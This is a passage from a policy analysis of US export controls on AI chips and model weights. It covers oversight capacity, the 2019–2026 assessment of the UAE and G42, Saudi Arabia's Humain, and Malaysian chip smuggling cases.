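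Hardly anyone seems to have used the scheme. As of October 2025, Chavez could find no data centre operator that had qualified, and the older scheme had been used only in China and India. He suggests that the requirements may be too strict, or that governments may prefer to negotiate large projects individually. The guidelines were still in the regulations in August 2026, but BIS removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule that November. The July 2026 rule for the UAE also relies on a list of approved companies, so the practice of approving operators has continued despite the low uptake.

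An operator refused approval under the scheme can still apply for ordinary licences. This is fair to the company, but operators have little reason to accept strict standing conditions if they expect to get an ordinary licence on easier terms.

### Who does the checking

BIS has few people abroad to check whether buyers keep their promises. In December 2024 a Senate subcommittee reported that BIS had 11 export control officers around the world. The bureau carried out about 1,500 end-use checks in fiscal year 2023, or roughly 136 per officer, although embassy staff and visiting agents do some of them. These checks cover every kind of controlled export, including aircraft parts and machine tools, so only a fraction involve AI chips.

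One officer in Singapore covered Southeast Asia and Australasia, a region that includes four of the five countries BIS named as diversion risks in November 2026. Congress has since raised the bureau's budget by about a fifth, but new officers need time to learn the work and permission from the host government to enter. A licence condition requiring quarterly logs from twenty sites achieves little if nobody has time to read them. Chavez also found no central US body responsible for monitoring how American AI technology is used abroad after approval.

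The number of checks can also give a misleading impression of coverage, because the exports left unchecked may be the most worrying ones. In the late 1990s, Congress required a visit to every high-performance computer exported to countries such as China, India and Russia. GAO's *Export Controls* reports that the Commerce Department had completed 104 of these visits and found nothing wrong, but hadn't verified another 286 exports, nearly two-thirds of them to China. Johnson told the Senate that the department thought it futile even to ask to see computers sent to China before June 1998, when it agreed to an inspection arrangement.

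### How breaches come to light

Government inspectors sometimes find breaches. GAO reports that an unfinished check had found that two computers may have been diverted to a military user. But several of the best-known cases became public in other ways. Washington learned about the American computers at the Russian nuclear weapons laboratory Chelyabinsk-70 after Russia's atomic energy minister boasted about them in January 1997, a few months after the sale. An employee reported Toshiba Machine's sales to the Soviet Union. In 2024 a Canadian company took apart a Huawei AI processor and found a chip made by TSMC in Taiwan, which US rules should have prevented Huawei from getting. By then, according to later estimates, TSMC had made about two million of these chips.

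The recent chip smuggling prosecutions came months or years after the first alleged shipments, and a smuggled chip could be used for much of its working life in that time. If model weights were stolen, a delay of even a few months would be too long.

The guarded Cray is an exception. The staff stopped an unapproved use before it happened, which they could do because every user had to come to them for access. An American operator that approves every account in a data centre has the same advantage, and can suspend a suspicious customer the same day. Logs are more useful for detecting leaks by people who already have access if the operator continuously sends copies abroad, so that nobody in the host country can alter them.

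A year with no known breaches is some evidence that the conditions are being met if the site has outside operators, working inspections and foreign copies of its logs, but it is hardly any evidence if nobody has visited.

### Who controls the ground

Supporters argue that safeguards make the host's politics matter less. *Silicon Statecraft* claims that American audits and control over access give Washington "real veto power". Chavez is less confident. He warns that a government's sovereignty over the physical site may override American influence if the legal arrangements are unclear. He also warns that export licences give Washington little ongoing information about how a system operates.

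Both are partly right, because a host government can stop most safeguards but usually can't do so secretly. If it refuses an inspector a visa or sends police into the building, the American operator will notice. When safeguards are good, officials therefore need to judge mainly whether the host will keep admitting outsiders, rather than whether it would leak in secret. They can often look at the host's record. Milhollin argued in 1990 that Brazil, Israel and India were already breaking earlier agreements on nuclear inspections, and a similar record today should count heavily against a host that offers American inspectors free access to its data centres.

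The exporter also has to act when someone refuses access. In the Israeli case, the site stayed closed and Washington changed the rule. If a host expects the same treatment, even a strict inspection clause won't influence its behaviour much.

A warning about chips may still be useful a few weeks late, because Washington can stop the next delivery and most of the hardware will probably still be there. But someone with access to unencrypted weights may need only an afternoon to copy them. A host that officials wouldn't trust with the weights for an afternoon shouldn't receive an unreleased model, even if it accepts every condition in the table.

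## The assessment of the United Arab Emirates, 2019 to 2026

The US government has changed its assessment of the United Arab Emirates more sharply than that of almost any other possible host. In 2022 American officials worried that the country was moving closer to China, but in July 2026 BIS put it in the same Country Group as Japan and South Korea. The same family ruled Abu Dhabi throughout, so a change of ruling family does not explain the shift.

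### G42 and its Chinese suppliers

In 2019 the UAE had close ties with both the United States and China. American aircraft flew from Al Dhafra air base, while the Emirati telecoms company Etisalat chose Huawei to supply 5G equipment. G42, an AI company then about a year old, built its systems with Huawei's help, according to a New York Times investigation that Fortune (2023) summarised.

G42's shareholders include the Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund Mubadala and the American investor Silver Lake. *American National Security For Sale*, a partisan report from June 2026 by Democrats on the Senate Banking Committee, says that G42's chairman, the national security adviser Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is the president's brother and also controls MGX, an AI investment firm. The report also describes close business ties between G42 and the Chinese genetics company BGI, and says that G42's chief executive,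 Peng Xiao, once ran a social media app that American intelligence agencies identified as an Emirati spying tool.

If the agencies were right, the app is evidence that an Emirati technology company would help its own government spy, which is different from helping China. But it also suggests that Emirati intelligence could get a copy of a model's weights from a local operator without a legal fight.

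### Fighter aircraft, a port and a closed base

In 2020 the first Trump administration agreed to sell the UAE up to 50 F-35 fighters after the UAE established relations with Israel. American officials wanted Huawei out of Emirati telecoms networks, since its equipment might help China watch the aircraft. The UAE suspended the talks in December 2021, objecting to the American conditions and the cost. When a Senate hearing took up the stalled sale in August 2022, the diplomat Barbara Leaf mentioned "a list of things" about China, according to Middle East Eye's *US intelligence assessed Chinese military was hosted at base in UAE*.

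One of those things was probably a port near Abu Dhabi. In 2021 The Wall Street Journal reported that China was building a military facility there, and then that the UAE had stopped the work at the request of the United States. An Emirati presidential adviser confirmed the halt but denied that the site was military. Leaked American documents later indicated that work had resumed within about a year.

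Middle East Eye also reports that around 2020 US agencies concluded that Chinese military personnel were at Zayed Military City, a base in Abu Dhabi. The Emiratis had refused to let Americans into part of it. The evidence is weak because it comes from two anonymous former officials, and neither would explain how the agencies knew or what the Chinese were doing there. Most armed forces keep some places closed to foreigners, but the refusal is still relevant to any data centre that depends on inspections.

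According to another leaked document, described in an Associated Press story carried by Fortune (2023), Russian intelligence officers claimed that Emirati security officials had agreed to work with them against American and British agencies. The UAE called the claim false. Such an agreement would be rare and alarming, but the document reported only the officers' claim, and they may have been boasting. US officials also warned that some of the leaked material had been doctored.

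### The missile allegation

The most serious allegation is that G42 gave Huawei technology that helped China extend the range of two air-to-air missiles, the PL-15 and PL-17 (The Week, *UAE allegedly gave China the key PL-15 missile tech that Pakistan used*, 2025). The technology apparently included software to optimise the missiles' flight. A longer range would let Chinese fighters shoot at American aircraft from further away. The allegation reached US agencies in 2022 and became public in October 2025, when the Financial Times reported it.

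G42 rejected "false and defamatory allegations" from sources "with questionable motive and intent". Huawei told the Financial Times that the claim was "entirely untrue". American officials disagreed about whether G42 knew that the technology would help the Chinese military. Middle East Eye's *UAE firm provided technology for China to upgrade missiles* notes that the UAE may not have broken any laws.

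Six people told the Financial Times about the intelligence, which makes it fairly certain that the intelligence existed. Their accounts don't independently confirm a transfer, though, because all six were describing the same intelligence. Later articles add little, since they rely on the Financial Times. Jack Burnham of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, calls the transfer "unconfirmed" in FDD's *New Tech Transfer Between UAE and China* (2025), but he still wants Washington to consider suspending further technology exports to the UAE.

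The Senate Democrats' version of the claim also goes further than the Financial Times's reporting. They describe the software as American technology, but the newspaper couldn't establish exactly what G42 had shared. If the software was American, G42 had failed to protect a supplier's secret. If G42 had developed it, sharing it with a Chinese partner would be worrying evidence about the company's intentions, but not about how well it guards other people's property.

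Officials in 2022 had to decide before they had proof. If the intelligence was right, G42, a company close to the ruler, had made the transfer deliberately. The sensible response was to withhold the most valuable technology until G42 cut its Chinese connections, and the Biden administration did roughly that. Its commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, reportedly told senior Emirati officials "one strike and you're out".

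### G42 chooses American suppliers

In 2023 the CIA sent an experienced officer, Jonny Gannon, to Abu Dhabi to find out whether G42 could be trusted. The Jerusalem Post, citing a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that he examined the company's leaders, partners and security practices. He then became the go-between who told Emirati officials what Washington wanted changed. His assessment resembled the Pentagon's test of capability and intent, carried out by an expert on site. But someone who has helped a company meet the requirements may be slow to conclude that it hasn't.

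That December, G42 announced that it would drop its Chinese hardware suppliers (Fortune, 2023). Peng Xiao told the Financial Times, "We cannot work with both sides." Microsoft invested in G42 in April 2024, with the private agreement on customers and compliance described earlier. Tarun Chhabra, a White House adviser, called the investment a "positive development" because it pushed out Huawei (Fortune, 2024).

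G42's own account may date its move away from Chinese companies too early. In January 2024, a House committee asked the Commerce Department to consider trade restrictions on G42. The company replied that since 2022 its strategy in advanced technologies had been to align with American partners and "not to engage with Chinese companies", according to EnterpriseAM. Yet it had announced the break with its Chinese hardware suppliers only a few weeks earlier. Perhaps the strategy came first and the equipment took longer to replace, but an assessor should date the change from when G42 removed the equipment.

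G42's Chinese investments are a harder problem. In July 2024 Bloomberg reported that Lunate, an Abu Dhabi investment firm, was taking over G42's China fund. The Senate Democrats describe this as an attempt to hide G42's ties to China. The transfer did leave G42 with fewer Chinese interests to protect. But it does very little to address concerns about the Emirati leadership's relationship with China, because the shares only moved from one Abu Dhabi company to another.

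That same month the Emirati ambassador to Washington stopped staff of the House China committee from meeting G42, a committee spokesperson said in The Hindu's *UAE blocks meetings between AI firm G42 and U.S. congressional staffers*. A company trying to show that it had nothing to hide would have done better to meet the staff, even though they aren't inspectors and the UAE had reason to expect a hostile meeting.

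### An agreement for 500,000 chips a year

In May 2025, two days after dropping the AI Diffusion Rule, President Trump announced in Abu Dhabi a far larger supply of chips than the rule would have allowed. The UAE could buy up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, of which 400,000 would go to data centres run by American companies and 100,000 to G42.

According to CSIS, about 13,000 of Nvidia's GB300s would have filled the UAE's whole quota under that rule. If all 500,000 chips supplied in a year were GB300s, they would be about 38 times that quota. G42's share would be equivalent to roughly 385,000 H100s a year, so the company would soon pass Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy's warning level of 400,000 over two years.

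According to The Cipher Brief, the White House said that the UAE had promised "stringent measures to prevent diversion". American officials still took months to license anything. Middle East Eye reported in July 2025 that they were holding up the deal over fears of Chinese access and debating whether to sell to Tahnoon's company, G42, at all. The first licences, in October, reportedly included nothing for G42. The company told Semafor that it could safely house and own the chips (*G42 leans on security in US chip talks*, 2025). On 19 November the Commerce Department approved 35,000 GB300s for G42.

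That is equivalent to about 135,000 H100s, well short of the May announcement. Commerce attached security and reporting requirements but didn't publicly explain why G42 was acceptable in November when it apparently hadn't been in October.

Most of the UAE's planned computing capacity has not been built yet. American and Emirati companies plan a five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, fifty times the size of the data centre that Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled. It will include Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster that G42 is building for OpenAI and its partners. In late October 2026, EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* still described the cluster's first 200 megawatts as due to start operating that year. The UAE therefore has much less to leak today than the announcements suggest, and the US government still has time to set conditions for the remaining capacity.

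According to TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*, G42 accepted a condition early in 2026 that it build a monitoring system to let American officials check whether anyone was using its Emirati clusters in breach of US export rules. Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, called the system "unprecedented" in testimony to Congress that February. He added that, to the best of his knowledge, G42 had cut its ties with China.

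A system like this could detect remote access if the records reach Washington before anyone at G42 can edit them. The Senate Democrats object that G42 owns the compliance framework it announced that month, and so can help write the standards it has to meet.

### The war with Iran

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, in a campaign the Americans called Operation Epic Fury. In March Iranian strikes hit Amazon data centres in the Gulf. Iran has also threatened the Stargate site.

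A missile attack on a data center can make it harder to detect whether chips have leaked to China. After a fire, an operator may have thousands of ruined servers and incomplete records, and could report a missing server as destroyed. Evacuations also leave fewer people watching the remaining servers. A host country in range of Iranian missiles should have to account for damaged chips by serial number and let inspectors examine the remains.

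The war improved the UAE's standing more than anything G42 had done about Huawei. The Jerusalem Post, again citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that Tahnoon and other officials approached the White House directly after the fighting began and asked for trade privileges like India's. India had gained those privileges after becoming a major defence partner of the United States in 2016, and the UAE received the same status in 2024.

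Helping in a war is better evidence of alignment than a vote at the UN, because it is dangerous. But Iran was the UAE's own enemy, so the UAE could help wholeheartedly and still want good relations with Beijing. Its help is also weak evidence about security. "The UAE has been a great partner with Iran", Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute told the Journal, referring to the war against Iran, but he didn't think this proved that the UAE could keep a data centre secure.

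### What the July 2026 rule allows

BIS published its decision on 10 July and put it into effect the same day, without asking for public comments. The Federal Register notice moved the UAE from D:4 to A:5 and also removed it from D:3, which covers chemical and biological weapons concerns. BIS kept the licence requirement for AI chips but exempted particular recipients.

| Recipient | AI chips without a licence | Military and dual-use goods under Strategic Trade Authorization | Expiry |
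|---|---|---|---|
| Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces | Yes | Yes | None |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | Yes | Yes | None |
| G42 and Core42, its cloud computing company | Yes | No | 6 April 2027 |
| MGX | No, but BIS intends to review applications favourably | No | None |
| Other companies, including state-owned ones | No, unless BIS approves them | No, unless BIS approves them | None |

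The treatment of the American companies fits the evidence fairly well, since their head offices are within reach of American courts. The exemption for government agencies is harder to defend. The Emirati armed forces can now import any number of AI chips without a licence, and the wording seems broad enough to include the intelligence services. Separate American rules against weapons programmes and certain other users still apply, but agencies will no longer have to explain to BIS in a licence application what they want the chips for.

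G42's exemption covers any of its addresses in the UAE and has no quantity limit. It does not require inspections, customer checks or logs. The main protection is a deadline of 6 April 2027, which the notice describes in two ways. According to the introduction, G42 and Core42 must apply again if they "fail to become U.S. companies" by then. Under the regulation itself, their approval expires on that date unless BIS announces otherwise. BIS also never defines what would make G42 a U.S. company.

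The deadline could encourage G42 to buy quickly, because it has 270 days to order chips without a licence and keeps whatever arrives. A shortage of finished buildings probably limits its purchases more than the rule does, since it would gain little from chips it can't plug in.

Other companies can ask to join the list. The Secretary of Commerce has 30 days to decide, after consulting the Secretary of State and the national security adviser. The committee that approves data centre operators under BIS's older scheme also includes the Defense and Energy departments, which have more experience with intelligence threats and sensitive computing.

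BIS estimates that the changes will eliminate about 50 licence applications a year and save $950 in paperwork. Some of those applications would have been for goods other than chips, but a single application can cover thousands of chips. Each application also let officials ask about customers and set conditions, which was presumably worth more than the savings.

### The reasons BIS gave

Most of the explanation in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) concerns the benefits of the relationship, which do not make a chip in Abu Dhabi less likely to reach China. The document says the UAE helped in the war, is America's largest trading partner in the Middle East and has invested more than $1 trillion in the United States. It adds that the country reaffirmed a promise to match its AI investments at home with spending on American data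 centres.

The notice addresses leakage directly in one paragraph. It describes the UAE as "a regional leader" in controlling sensitive trade and says BIS has an export control officer there who works closely with the authorities. Both points are relevant, but BIS gave no figures for inspections, seizures or prosecutions, and it compared the UAE only with its neighbours. The paragraph also acknowledges that smuggling networks might try to exploit the country's ports and its new status.

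The UAE also belongs to none of the four international groups that coordinate export controls. Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, pointed to this gap in an August letter, describing the UAE as the only A:5 country outside all four (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). India, the precedent the Emiratis cited, joined three of the groups before BIS promoted it in 2018. Membership commits a government to common control lists and regular exchanges of information, though it doesn't guarantee good enforcement.

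Warren's letter also cites a Politico report that the administration overruled Commerce Department staff who had warned of diversion to China. If the report is accurate, the people who knew most about Emirati enforcement had less confidence in it than the notice suggests.

### The money

Warren's main accusation is corruption. Four days before President Trump's inauguration in January 2025, a company linked to Tahnoon agreed to buy 49 percent of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency business, for about half a billion dollars. The Senate Democrats write that at least $187 million went to Trump family entities up front. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) reports that MGX later used World Liberty's digital currency for a $2 billion investment in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. In the Senate Banking Committee's *Senator Warren Statement on Trump Administration's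 Removing Export Controls on AI Chips* (2026), released in July, Warren called the new rule a "corrupt deal".

The White House denies any conflict of interest. Helberg told Congress that the accusation assumed the UAE had obtained something it otherwise couldn't have, whereas Washington wants to export AI chips. The earlier approvals support his argument, since the administration approved chips for Saudi Arabia's Humain and the UAE's G42 in the same week. The July rule is harder to explain this way, because it gave the UAE privileges that Saudi Arabia didn't get. No investigation has found that anyone acted improperly.

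These payments aren't evidence that G42 would leak anything, but they affect how much an outsider should infer from the approval. Approval is good evidence that a host is safe if officials would have refused an unsafe one, but hardly any evidence if they would have approved it anyway, for money or out of gratitude for help in a war. Anyone judging the UAE therefore needs to go back to the records of equipment, customers and inspections.

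### What Washington gave up

Andrew Leber, Alasdair Phillips-Robins and Sam Winter-Levy argue in Just Security that the United States gave away its control over computing and got very little for it. Export licences had limited Chinese customers' access to Emirati data centres, and those limits ended with the licence requirement. American officials also have less information and authority to protect model weights. Israel, Saudi Arabia and other Gulf states will probably ask for the same terms.

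Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, replied that the decision would strengthen AI security and called some of the commentary "inaccurate" (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*). BIS's case is still the one it made in July, that the UAE is committed to preventing diversion and has earned its status as a military partner.

The critics have the stronger case about July. BIS could have rewarded the UAE with faster licences and kept the conditions. Part of their complaint has been out of date since November, because the remote access rule also covers Emirati data centres. G42's monitoring system could help enforce that rule if the system works as Helberg described. But the rule does not protect model weights, and Washington has lost the chance to set security standards before each large shipment.

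### G42 looks for an American owner

In July 2026, people familiar with the discussions told The Wall Street Journal that G42 planned to become an American company, mostly owned by American investors. By September it was only in exploratory talks. TNW, citing Bloomberg, reports that the options included bringing in an American majority shareholder or setting up a new company in the United States, and that G42 had not made a final decision. G42 declined to comment.

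These options differ in how well they would protect the weights. An American parent that appointed the chief executive, employed the security staff and held the encryption keys would be a real obstacle to an Emirati official who wanted them. A new Delaware holding company, with Tahnoon still as chairman and the same people running the data centres, would change the legal structure but little else. Silver Lake and Microsoft already own shares in G42, so American investment alone has not settled the US government's doubts.

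American ownership might also help G42 outside the UAE. G42 needed special permission for chips in the UAE in 2026, but with an American parent it could bring them without a licence into Malaysia and the other countries on BIS's November list of diversion risks.

### The six questions in 2022 and 2026

| Question | 2022 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What is hosted | G42's own systems, with Huawei as a major supplier | Chips for G42, with no limit on new purchases until April 2027; American-run sites; Stargate UAE under construction |
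| Who could compel the operator | The state, and Tahnoon as chairman | The same at G42; harder at sites that American companies run |
| Ties to the rival | Huawei equipment, Chinese investments, the missile allegation, the port and reported troops | G42 has dropped Huawei; another Abu Dhabi firm took over its China fund; the port and troops remain unclear |
| Enforcement so far | A known route for smuggled technology | Improved, according to BIS, which gave no figures |
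| Will alignment last | American officials saw a drift towards China | Closer to Washington since the war |
| Conditions and leverage | No licence requirement for AI chips; American aircraft and technology to bargain with | The April deadline, G42's monitoring and the November rule; no licence conditions on new chips for exempt recipients |

Security did improve in some respects. Removing Huawei equipment closed one route Chinese spies could have used to enter G42's systems, and American operators now control the Emirati state's access to some of the most valuable equipment. The monitoring system may also prove useful. An official who was right to refuse G42 in 2022 could reasonably have approved a limited number of chips by late 2025.

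Other facts have stayed the same or are still unknown. Tahnoon can still make requests both as chairman and as national security adviser. No published evidence settles the missile allegation, and the passing of four years does not make it less likely to be true. Middle East Eye could not establish whether the Chinese personnel had left Zayed Military City. The UAE and China held a joint air force exercise in Xinjiang in 2024.

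Washington's priorities changed more than the evidence did. The Biden administration used access to technology mainly to pull the UAE away from China. The Trump administration also wanted customers for American AI, Emirati investment and help against Iran. G42 needed a licence with security conditions in November 2025 but no longer did by July 2026. The main public developments between those dates were the monitoring system and the war. Monitoring was a reason to relax some conditions, but Washington could have thanked the UAE over the war without giving it unlimited chips.

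On this evidence, an American company could reasonably run a released model for customers in the UAE, provided it controls access and can delete the weights from abroad. Chips that G42 runs itself are riskier, and the case for allowing them depends on how well the monitoring works. The weights of an unreleased model should not be stored at a site where Tahnoon's staff could access them.

BIS has until 6 April 2027 to decide what to do about G42. By then it should know who would appoint the company's managers under any American owner, and whether the monitoring records go directly to the US government. It should also ask whether any companies in the former China fund rent G42's chips.

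## Saudi Arabia, Malaysia and India judged by the same questions

Saudi Arabia shares most of the features that made American officials nervous about the UAE, including a senior royal who chairs the main AI company, yet BIS promoted only the UAE. Malaysia and India both elect their governments, but of the two, only Malaysian companies need a licence for advanced AI chips. The six questions help to identify how much of this treatment reflects a risk of leakage rather than other causes.

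### What Humain runs

Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman launched Humain in May 2025. By September 2026 the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, though it had set no date. Arab News' *From launch to IPO* (2026) lists Nvidia, AMD, Amazon, Microsoft and xAI among Humain's partners and puts the company's possible future capacity at several gigawatts.

It has much less than that today. In November 2025 the Commerce Department let Humain buy up to 35,000 GB300s, the same number as G42, subject to security and reporting requirements. In October 2026 Humain announced another 84 megawatts of Nvidia systems, including 50 megawatts for an American customer it didn't name, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026) puts this at about 27,000 chips,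 with the first due by the end of the year. The UAE's agreement with Washington allows up to 500,000 chips a year.

An American customer is less of a safeguard than an American operator. The customer can encrypt its stored files and choose which models to load, but if Humain runs the building, Humain's engineers can still reach the machines.

Humain also has foreign customers. An AMD system that went live in August serves clients "in the Kingdom and beyond", according to TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026). An assessor should ask who the foreign customers are, because BIS's November rule restricts renting large amounts of computing to Chinese companies. A share sale might make Humain publish more about its finances and large shareholders, but small investors couldn't overrule the crown prince.

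### Saudi links with China and Russia

Some of the Saudi institutions that want American chips also work with Chinese AI companies. In 2024 a venture fund owned by Aramco, the state oil company, invested in Zhipu, a Chinese AI developer that the US government put on a trade blacklist in January 2025. Aramco announced in February 2025 that it was running a DeepSeek model in its own data centre. Researchers at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology built an Arabic language model with colleagues in Shenzhen, and the Financial Times reported in 2023 that some staff feared the university would lose access to American chips because of the partnership.

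These links carry very different risks. A downloaded DeepSeek model sends nothing to China. The investment in Zhipu gives Saudi investors a reason to want a Chinese developer to succeed. Joint research puts people who use American chips in regular contact with Chinese specialists. The research partnership would worry me most if the same staff could also access an American company's models.

The military links are older. In the 1980s Saudi Arabia secretly bought ballistic missiles from China, and American agencies found out only in 1988, after the missiles had started to arrive. When the US ambassador delivered a protest, King Fahd had him replaced instead of answering the complaint, which is also relevant to how the kingdom might respond to inspections. CNN reported in 2021 that US agencies believed China was now helping the kingdom make its own missiles. Few American partners have a tie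 like this, so it is stronger evidence than trade or a naval exercise.

Russia matters less in Saudi Arabia's case. The two countries coordinate oil production and signed a military cooperation agreement in 2021, but Saudi Arabia never bought the Russian S-400 air defense system, though it discussed doing so.

Humain's chief executive, Tareq Amin, promised in 2025 that the company wouldn't buy Huawei equipment. Avoiding Huawei was much easier for Humain than for G42, because Humain was founded that year and had no Huawei systems to remove. The promise also doesn't bind the telecoms company stc, which the same sovereign wealth fund controls and which has used Huawei equipment in its 5G network. Someone checking the promise would need to know whose network carries Humain's traffic.

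### The F-35 promise

In November 2025 President Trump said he would sell F-35s to Saudi Arabia. The New York Times had just reported that the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency feared China could obtain the aircraft's technology by spying or through China's security partnership with Saudi Arabia. A similar worry about Huawei had helped stall the sale of F-35s to the United Arab Emirates four years earlier.

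Trump went ahead anyway and named Saudi Arabia a major non-NATO ally, which makes some arms purchases and military cooperation easier. At the same meeting, the crown prince raised his promised investment in the United States from $600 billion to almost $1 trillion. The administration had a specific warning about leakage and decided that other things mattered more. It has time to attach conditions, because new F-35 customers usually wait years for their aircraft.

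### Why Saudi companies still need a licence

Being a major non-NATO ally doesn't change a country's Country Group. Saudi Arabia remains in D:4, so the licence requirement still applies. Microsoft therefore needs a licence to bring such chips to Riyadh but not to Johor, even though BIS names Malaysia as a diversion risk.

The UAE's better status probably owes more to diplomacy than to export enforcement. Like the UAE, Saudi Arabia belongs to none of the international export control groups. But the UAE helped in the war with Iran and has relations with Israel. Saudi Arabia's crown prince said in November 2025 that he wanted relations with Israel too, but only with a clear path to a Palestinian state.

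The Saudi arrangement is better for preventing leakage, since Washington can still threaten to refuse Humain's next shipment. That threat matters because, according to *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk* (Hancock, 2026), the Gulf has bet heavily on Nvidia.

The crown prince is in his early forties, so age alone is unlikely to bring a new ruler soon. But his own policy has changed sharply, in ways that a forecast based only on changes of leader would have missed. He helped blockade Qatar in 2017 and made peace with it in 2021, and in 2023 he restored relations with Iran in a deal reached in Beijing.

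### Malaysia's data centres and their Chinese customers

In 2018, Malaysian voters removed a coalition that had governed for 61 years. The country has drawn nearly $100 billion of data centre investment since 2021, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026) puts investment in data centres and cloud computing in the first nine months of 2026 at 123.5 billion ringgit, or roughly $30 billion. Many of the sites are in Johor, just across the water from Singapore, where land and electricity are scarce.

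Chinese companies are important customers of Malaysia's data centres. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, has rented a lot of capacity in Johor, and DayOne, one of the largest local operators, began as the international arm of the Chinese company GDS. Malaysian ministers have less influence over privately owned operators like DayOne, and Beijing may have some influence over them too.

In June 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, used the data to train AI models on about 300 rented servers, and planned to take the results home. Malaysia's trade ministry said it was checking whether anyone had broken the law, and Fortune (2025) quotes a Chinese reply about keeping trade in the region "free and open". The US government still allowed most such rentals. Monitoring only internet traffic could have missed the training data,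 because the engineers brought it into the country on hard drives.

### Huawei's AI chips, announced and withdrawn

In May 2025 Teo Nie Ching, a Malaysian deputy minister, announced that Malaysia would be the first country to run a national AI system on Huawei's Ascend chips, with 3,000 of them in place by 2026. Days earlier, BIS had warned that using these chips anywhere might break American export rules. Teo's office withdrew the remarks within a day. The trade ministry called the project a private initiative, and Huawei said it hadn't sold Ascend chips in Malaysia.

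Running Huawei chips doesn't by itself leak American technology, but it could bring Huawei engineers into buildings that also hold Nvidia servers. An assessor would want to know whether the project shared a site with such servers. The reversal is good evidence that Malaysia cared about American objections, but it doesn't show what happened to the project afterwards.

Many countries have ties to China like Malaysia's other ones. China has been Malaysia's largest trading partner since 2009, and the company building its second 5G network chose Huawei and ZTE as suppliers. But the two countries also dispute waters in the South China Sea, and Malaysia has had defence arrangements with Britain and Australia since 1971. Malaysia appears to be hedging, so the main worries are smuggling and remote access.

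### The permit rule

In March 2025 Malaysia's trade minister said Washington had asked him to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips into the country, so that servers didn't "suddenly move to another ship" (Fortune, 2025). That July Malaysia began requiring exporters of high-performance American AI chips to get a permit and give at least 30 days' notice (Fortune, 2025).

Customs officers have used the rule. In June 2026 they seized 72 servers, worth 52.9 million ringgit, that had been declared as "computer components" at Kuala Lumpur's airport (The Straits Times, *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport*, 2026). In October Malaysia announced that it had intercepted another shipment, worth $12.2 million, that was labelled as electric components and bound for a different Asian country (Fortune, *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips*,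 2026). These seizures are better evidence of enforcement than a minister's promise. Still, the $12.2 million shipment was worth only about 4 percent as much as the servers that the owner of Earthmade Computer allegedly routed through Malaysia and Singapore.

Malaysia made a broader promise in an October 2025 trade agreement with the United States, agreeing to align with American export controls and keep its companies from undermining them. In February 2026, the US Supreme Court struck down the tariffs that had given Malaysia much of its reason to make that agreement. The permit rule is safer to rely on because customs can enforce it whatever happens to the agreement.

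### Servers through Singapore and Malaysia

Prosecutors have described several alleged schemes in the region. The amounts measure different things and may overlap, so adding them up would be misleading.

| Case | Alleged route | Alleged scale |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore, from February 2025 | American suppliers to Singapore, then Malaysia; final destination unclear | Servers worth about $390 million |
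| Los Angeles, August 2025 | California to China through Singapore and Malaysia | At least 20 shipments |
| Florida, November 2025 | Alabama to China through Malaysia and Thailand | 400 older Nvidia chips; about $3.9 million received from China |
| New York, March 2026 | Through Taiwan and Southeast Asia to China | $2.5 billion of servers bought, $510 million of them diverted within weeks |
| California, October 2026 | Through Malaysia and Singapore to China | More than $300 million |

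The Florida case shows how small a scheme can be. Its alleged income would have bought only about a dozen top-end servers, although Fortune (2025) describes it as an elaborate network. The New York case, which the US Department of Justice brought against the people linked to Super Micro, is by far the largest, going by the amounts in Converge Digest. The indictment doesn't name the Southeast Asian company, so the $2.5 billion can't fairly be counted against Malaysia.

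Singapore's case began with an anonymous tip. Prosecutors allege that between November 2023 and February 2025 executives of the Aperia group falsely told Dell, Super Micro and Asus that an Aperia company would be the end user of servers (Chua, *Nvidia chips case*, 2026). Police have frozen a bungalow worth about S$55 million and seized about S$1 million from bank accounts. In November 2026 prosecutors charged a fifth person, a director of a company that allegedly helped to acquire 917 of the servers in 41 transactions (AsiaOne, *Nvidia chips fraud*, 2026). They have also charged six companies. Lying to a supplier for gain is a crime under Singapore's own law, so prosecutors didn't have to enforce American export law.

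A well-known statistic exaggerates how much of Nvidia's product goes to Singapore. *Man handed 41 charges in relation to Nvidia chips case* (Tan, 2026) reports that companies there accounted for 22 percent of Nvidia's billings in one quarter, but goods physically delivered to the country made up less than 1 percent of its revenue. The figures differ because many companies pay their bills from a Singapore office. Investigators therefore have to trace deliveries. These led to Malaysia, and in March 2025 Singapore's home affairs minister still couldn't say whether the servers had stayed there (Fortune, 2025).

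Malaysian police opened their own investigation with customs, the central bank and the tax authority in April 2025. Nineteen months later, the home minister called the investigation very complex and announced no charges, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia probing alleged Nvidia AI chip diversion since April 2025* (2026). The delay could be due to weak evidence, a hard case or little urgency.

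### Megaspeed

Megaspeed's history shows how hard it can be to tell whether a customer is Chinese. Thairath Online reports that the company grew out of the Singapore subsidiary of 7Road, a Chinese games company. About five months after the first American chip controls, 7Road sold the subsidiary to a British Virgin Islands company controlled by Megaspeed's founder. Such a sale could formally take a buyer outside BIS's test for companies with a Chinese parent.

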